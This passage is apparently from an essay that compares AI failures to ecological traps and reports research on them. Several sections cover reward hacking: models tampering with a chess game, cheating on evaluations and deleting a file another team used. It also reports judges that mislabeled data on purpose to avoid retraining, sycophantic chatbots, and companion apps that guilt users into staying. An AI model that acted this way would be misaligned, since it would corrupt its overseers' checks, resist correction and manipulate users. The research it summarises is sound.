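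Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so we cannot infer from them how common it is. Evidence from recent models is harder to interpret. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* describes a study of OpenAI's o3 in which researchers used invented documents to implant beliefs about what a grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences. This would be goal misgeneralization if the grader had rewarded only good work, because o3 would be pursuing the grader's approval instead of good work. If the grader also rewarded bad work, o3 was learning what its training rewarded.

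### Reward hacking in current models

There is far more evidence of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a much stronger program. One model, o3, tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

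The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests where models search a simulated computer system for a hidden code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute's report, found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of its 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%.

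More recent tests show a much wider range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences fit AISI's conclusion that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

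*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent is not much like a mayfly on asphalt, since it did free up the space. The person who relies on the result is more like the mayfly, because a passed check is normally a sign of good work, and reward hacking produces a passed check even when the work is not good.

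Such a sign can be useless even to professional evaluators. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Reward hacking is also harder to remove than the cue in a typical trap. Adding a white grid to a solar panel makes it less attractive to insects, and the panel does not adapt to the change, whereas a model told not to cheat may switch methods. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from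 searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, while 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated. When agents with that experience moved to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions.

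Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can occur in the same system. If flawed checks reward cheating in training, the system may keep cheating even where the checks are sound. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat a badly specified objective and a badly generalized one as separate gaps between what developers intend and what a model does. They argue that strong optimization can turn either gap into a serious failure.

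### Two objections to comparisons with evolution

Quintin Pope objects to a popular version of the evolutionary comparison, which treats people's taste for ice cream as an example of misgeneralization. He regards it as ordinary reinforcement, in which someone eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again. In his view, that person has learned in the modern environment, with a reward system that evolution supplied. Their ancestors' experiences are not part of their training data, so no trained system has moved from an old environment to a new one.

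This is a good objection to treating learned habits as misgeneralization, and it applies to the gannets that learn to follow fishing boats. But it doesn't apply to turtle hatchlings, which head for the light on their first night, before any reward could have taught them to. They respond to light in a way that evolved on dark beaches, and they do so on a lit beach without further training, much as the CoinRun agent kept its trained behavior in the new levels.

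Kaj Sotala objects for a different reason, arguing that evolution never optimized organisms for fitness the way developers optimize a model for a task. Selection favors particular traits, and it can later favor others. Light-colored peppered moths did best in England until factories blackened their surroundings, and then dark ones did best until pollution fell again. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait at a given time, but it is not a fixed target. Sotala argues that humans still mostly want what selection favored, including sex and caring for children. Since developers can keep the training criterion constant, AI systems should be even more likely to keep doing what training selected them for.

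A hatchling near a lamp fits Sotala's description well. It still does exactly what selection favored, so it would be wrong to think of fitness as something evolution intended and the hatchling misunderstood. But it is still in a trap, since it would have done better to crawl to the sea. A constant criterion also doesn't guarantee that an AI system learns the right goal. The reward in CoinRun was always the coin, but the coin was also always in the same place, so the agent could succeed without learning anything about coins. Sotala's optimism is more plausible when training regularly separates the goal from its proxies. The CoinRun results suggest that, in a simple game at least, they need not be separated very often.

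### Retraining, and knowing better

Unlike evolution, designers can test a system before releasing it, inspect how it works and retrain it on more varied data. They can also build in a safeguard before it is needed and accept its drawbacks, as with the upper limit that selection would have removed in the signal-detection example. Shah and colleagues suggest building systems that keep track of several possible goals and consult a person when those goals conflict. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the new levels came to pursue the coin, although it received no information about rewards there.

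It is hard to know what to vary during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a woman named Alice. Its training data could not have shown that she would prefer video calls once the pandemic began. Many other things also stay the same throughout training, and designers may not think to vary them.

Retraining can also introduce new problems, because designers choose among systems using tests that are themselves proxies. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that reproduced according to their scores on an alignment test. In one version, 10% of the available beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they tended to score well but do harm. By the end, about 32% of the beliefs in the population were deceptive. Developers can improve their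 tests, and deception fell substantially when the simulation combined better evaluators with changing tests. But some current models may resist correction. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* reports that judges based on Anthropic's Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behavior they endorsed.

The hatchling cannot tell the lamp from the sea, but some AI systems do seem to know that they are breaking the rules. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In other cases, models described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. Clearer rules might help with a misunderstanding, just as being able to tell lamps from the sea would protect a hatchling. They would help much less with a system that understands what its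 designers want but has learned to pursue the proxy for its own sake.

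## Do systems optimized for engagement trap people?

Systems optimized for engagement may partly trap people, but researchers have not yet shown the whole pattern of a trap in people. The best evidence is on chatbots that flatter their users. People rate flattering answers higher than critical ones, and come away surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. The results for social media feeds are weaker, and those for AI companions are mixed. In all of these cases, the person is in the mayfly's position, and the AI system is part of the changed environment, like the asphalt.

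### Two proxies, one on top of the other

A company that runs a feed or a chatbot cannot directly observe how much it benefits its users, so it uses clicks, time spent, ratings and return visits as a proxy. Engagement optimization means selecting content or responses to raise these numbers.

Users also rely on cues, because they cannot see directly whether a friend is loyal, a claim is true or a piece of news is worth knowing. The company's proxy depends on these cues, since users click on, praise and return to whatever seems good to them.

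| Product | What the person wants | Cue the person goes by | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Useful news | Moral outrage, other people's approval | Replies, reposts, time spent |
| Chatbot that gives advice | Sound judgment | Agreement | Ratings, return visits |
| AI companion | A good friend | Warmth, constant attention | Time spent, return visits |

When a company raises a chatbot's average user rating, it can make the chatbot's answers a less reliable cue for users. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether they behaved well in a quarrel, and 80 of them did. Version A tells those 80 that they were right and the other 20 that they were wrong. Version B tells all 100 that they were right. Users give 6 points out of 7 to an answer that agrees with them and 5 points to one that doesn't. Version A averages 5.8 and version B averages 6.0, so the company keeps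 B. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery or noticing it, because they see only a slightly better score.

Users can no longer use agreement to judge whether they are right. Version A agreed with people only when they were right, but when version B agrees, the chance that the person is right is still 80%, the same as before they asked. Green leaves in the sprayed forest lost their value as a signal in the same way.

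Repeating the process exaggerates the cue. If the company next compares versions that differ in warmth, and ratings rise with warmth, it keeps the warmest version and starts the following round from there. Human friends get tired, busy or annoyed, which limits how warm and attentive they can be. Software has no such limit, so repeated rounds can make it warmer and more attentive than any friend could be, until users start to find it too much. Unlike with asphalt, the optimization itself produces the stronger cue, so Goodhart's law also applies.

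Real feeds work in a similar way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. People who post can also learn which posts rank highly and write more like them, so some of the exaggeration may come from other users.

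### Traps that people set on purpose

Some pest controllers deliberately set the kind of trap that the company in the example sets by accident. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, describe researchers who isolated the plant odors that attract stem-boring moths, then looked for plants that gave off as many of these odors as possible but were poor food for the larvae. Farmers can grow these plants around a food crop to draw the moths away.

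A campaign against feral goats in the Galápagos used other goats as bait. Managers put radio collars on captured females and released them, and the females joined the remaining wild goats and led hunters to them. Hormone implants later kept the females in heat, which attracted the wary males that had escaped. In Robertson and colleagues' terms, the implants turned an equal-preference trap into a severe one.

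The same review advises managers to make escape harder by combining several cues or changing them over time. A feed can make such changes without anyone planning them. If people tire of one kind of post, they click on it less, and the feed ranks other kinds higher.

But a pest trap has to kill animals or stop them from breeding, whereas a company loses money if its customers leave. Fishing is a closer comparison, because people who fish for a living need fish next year too. Robertson and colleagues leave hunting and fishing out of their case studies because these usually aim for a sustained harvest. An engagement-optimized product may also do no harm, unlike a trap crop, which is meant to be bad for larvae, because a video can be popular simply because it is good.

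Some companion apps come closer to deliberate traps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites an audit of five major platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. Some companions made users feel guilty for neglecting them, and others implied that users needed permission to go. In an experiment, these tactics kept people engaged longer. The companies usually earn money from engagement, so they have a motive, but the audit can't show whether someone wrote this behavior into the apps or training produced it.

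De Freitas argues that such tactics work on two motives at once, because a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. Something similar happens to aquatic insects, although he does not make the comparison. They are especially likely to lay eggs on a surface that polarizes light if there is a lamp above it. The surface provides a cue they use to find water, and the lamp provides one they use to navigate by the moon. Robertson and colleagues suggest that such combinations mislead animals because the cues rarely or never occurred together in the past.

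### The evolutionary argument

Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, apply the broader idea of mismatch to AI. They call a mismatch "hijacked" when people come to prefer something new, such as manufactured sugar, to what their preference evolved for. One of their examples is online dating. Our ancestors met perhaps a few dozen potential partners in a lifetime, while a dating app with AI-generated pictures can show someone hundreds in a short time. The number of people who might want a relationship has not changed, but committing to one of them may seem less urgent.

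Lim and colleagues also predict that people will distrust AI, because a humanlike machine may seem like a member of a rival group. Both predictions could be right, since the products offer different cues. But a theory that predicts both attraction and avoidance is hard to test unless it specifies when to expect each. Some of the findings they cite are also evidence against the fear that AI will replace human partners. In one experiment, people in relationships who flirted with a virtual agent desired their real partners more afterward.

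Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, argues more narrowly that AI companions are supernormal stimuli. He compares them to the giant plaster egg that an oystercatcher will choose over its own. A companion offers endless patience, attention and approval, and it can adapt to each user. Mishra believes that the companies do this knowingly, and cites an ethics paper and a news article about Character.AI. He acknowledges that people vary in susceptibility and that some will benefit.

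This argument is hard to test because almost anything popular can be called supernormal. Mishra's examples, many of them from a book by Deirdre Barrett, include processed food, pornography, television, video games and beauty standards. To support the claim, researchers would need to name the cue, measure its natural range and show that people respond more strongly beyond that range, as the experiment with oil trays did for flies. They would have to show separately that the response does harm.

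According to a theory by William Brady and colleagues, as summarized by Milli and colleagues, people learn from others by paying special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. A bias toward these cues may have been useful in the past. But an algorithm that selects for attention will show people more and more of this information, which can give them a false picture of others and lead to conflict.

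Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, explicitly connects evolutionary mismatch with proxy failure. Sacco argues that the brain's dopamine system evolved to estimate an action's net benefit when resources were limited, and that manufacturers now engineer products that trigger this system without providing the benefit. The commentary covers addictive goods in general and does not test feeds or chatbots.

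### Feeds

The ecologists' three conditions for a trap can be applied to people by measuring welfare instead of fitness. Researchers would have to show that people prefer the system, measure their welfare, and find that it is worse than it would be with the alternative. Welfare is harder to measure than fitness. An ecologist can count fledglings, but researchers who study people have to choose between measures such as mood, loneliness and what people say they value, and these may give conflicting results.

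Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but, as with bird density, there could be another explanation: people may choose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing the two timelines helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow.

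The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Readers felt angrier, but also slightly happier. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, readers rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

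In Twitter's own randomized experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, which is evidence that they prefer it. Time spent is not quite the same as choosing, although users could switch to the chronological timeline. If we measure welfare by what people say they want, the political tweets meet the third condition, but the feed as a whole does not.

These effects are small compared with those in animals. Robertson and colleagues combined 27 papers on evolutionary traps and found an average effect on survival or reproduction of 1.3 standard deviations. They included only papers that had clearly demonstrated a trap, so we would expect a large average. The feed study measured immediate reactions, which may fade or accumulate. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political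 hostility over periods of up to three months, but those experiments could not detect harm caused by the ranking changing what everybody posts.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers tested ranking posts by what people say they want. They selected the ten tweets that each user valued most from the roughly twenty they had collected. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. What people say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it may favor agreement, much as ranking by clicks favors outrage.

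### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more or less sycophantic.

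Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of such answers. In two, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes.

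This is fairly good evidence of preference. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see one kind of answer, so they could compare how attractive the two kinds were, although nobody chose between them. They measured whether people said they would return, but not whether they did.

The evidence of harm is less direct. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterward and did not check whether any friendship suffered. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The real conflicts had no such verdict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

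The results also depend on what the flattering chatbot was compared with. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so some of the difference may come from unusually harsh criticism. They did not include a neutral version because readers often took neutral answers for approval. The experiments therefore show that flattery compares badly with disapproval, at least when the user is in the wrong, but they do not show how it compares with a balanced answer.

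Unlike mayflies, people can share their experiences, complain and leave. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a public backlash against its sycophancy. Species usually take much longer to evolve out of a trap. But people may complain about flattery only when it is blatant. The flattering replies in the imagined disputes came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the problem did not begin with the update. According to the preprint, participants in the live chats called the flattering chatbot fair or objective about as often as the critical one. In another experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

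They may not learn from experience either. Like the frog that leaves her pond, someone who decides not to apologize may never see the harm that decision caused.

### Companions and loneliness

AI companions seem to help lonely people in the short term. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion app improved in well-being compared with students without it.

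Comparing AI companions with human company is a more useful way to decide whether they are a trap. In another study that De Freitas describes, texting with a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. If the result holds up, a better option than the chatbot exists, but we still don't know whether people would choose the chatbot over it, because the researchers decided who texted with whom.

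In the largest early trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less with others and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

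Loneliness may have caused the heavy use, rather than the other way around. The preregistered questions in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the type of voice and conversation, which the researchers assigned, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one made people more or less lonely than not using one.

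The randomized part of the trial gives little support to the idea of a trap. People used the engaging voice longest, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage shrank with heavier use. Since the average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

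Newer work has not settled the question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, though this may reflect who turns to AI companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the evidence on social well-being as mixed, with effects that depend on age, attachment style and patterns of use. Heavy, dependent use seems riskiest for people who already have little human support.

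*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the result that looks most like a trap. In randomized trials with 3,534 people, researchers adjusted a model internally to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They gained no discernible psychological or social health benefit. This at least partly meets the preference condition for a trap, but a lack of benefit is not harm. People would be worse off if the time they spent with the model replaced something better, as may happen to a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle.

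These trials also varied the strength of the cue, as a test of the supernormal claim requires. Models with moderate relationship-seeking behavior were the most appealing, and stronger versions were less attractive. People therefore seem to have an upper limit, as some of the flies on the oil trays may have. That limit protects them from the most extreme companions, but a company that optimized for attachment would build the moderate version, because attachment was strongest there.
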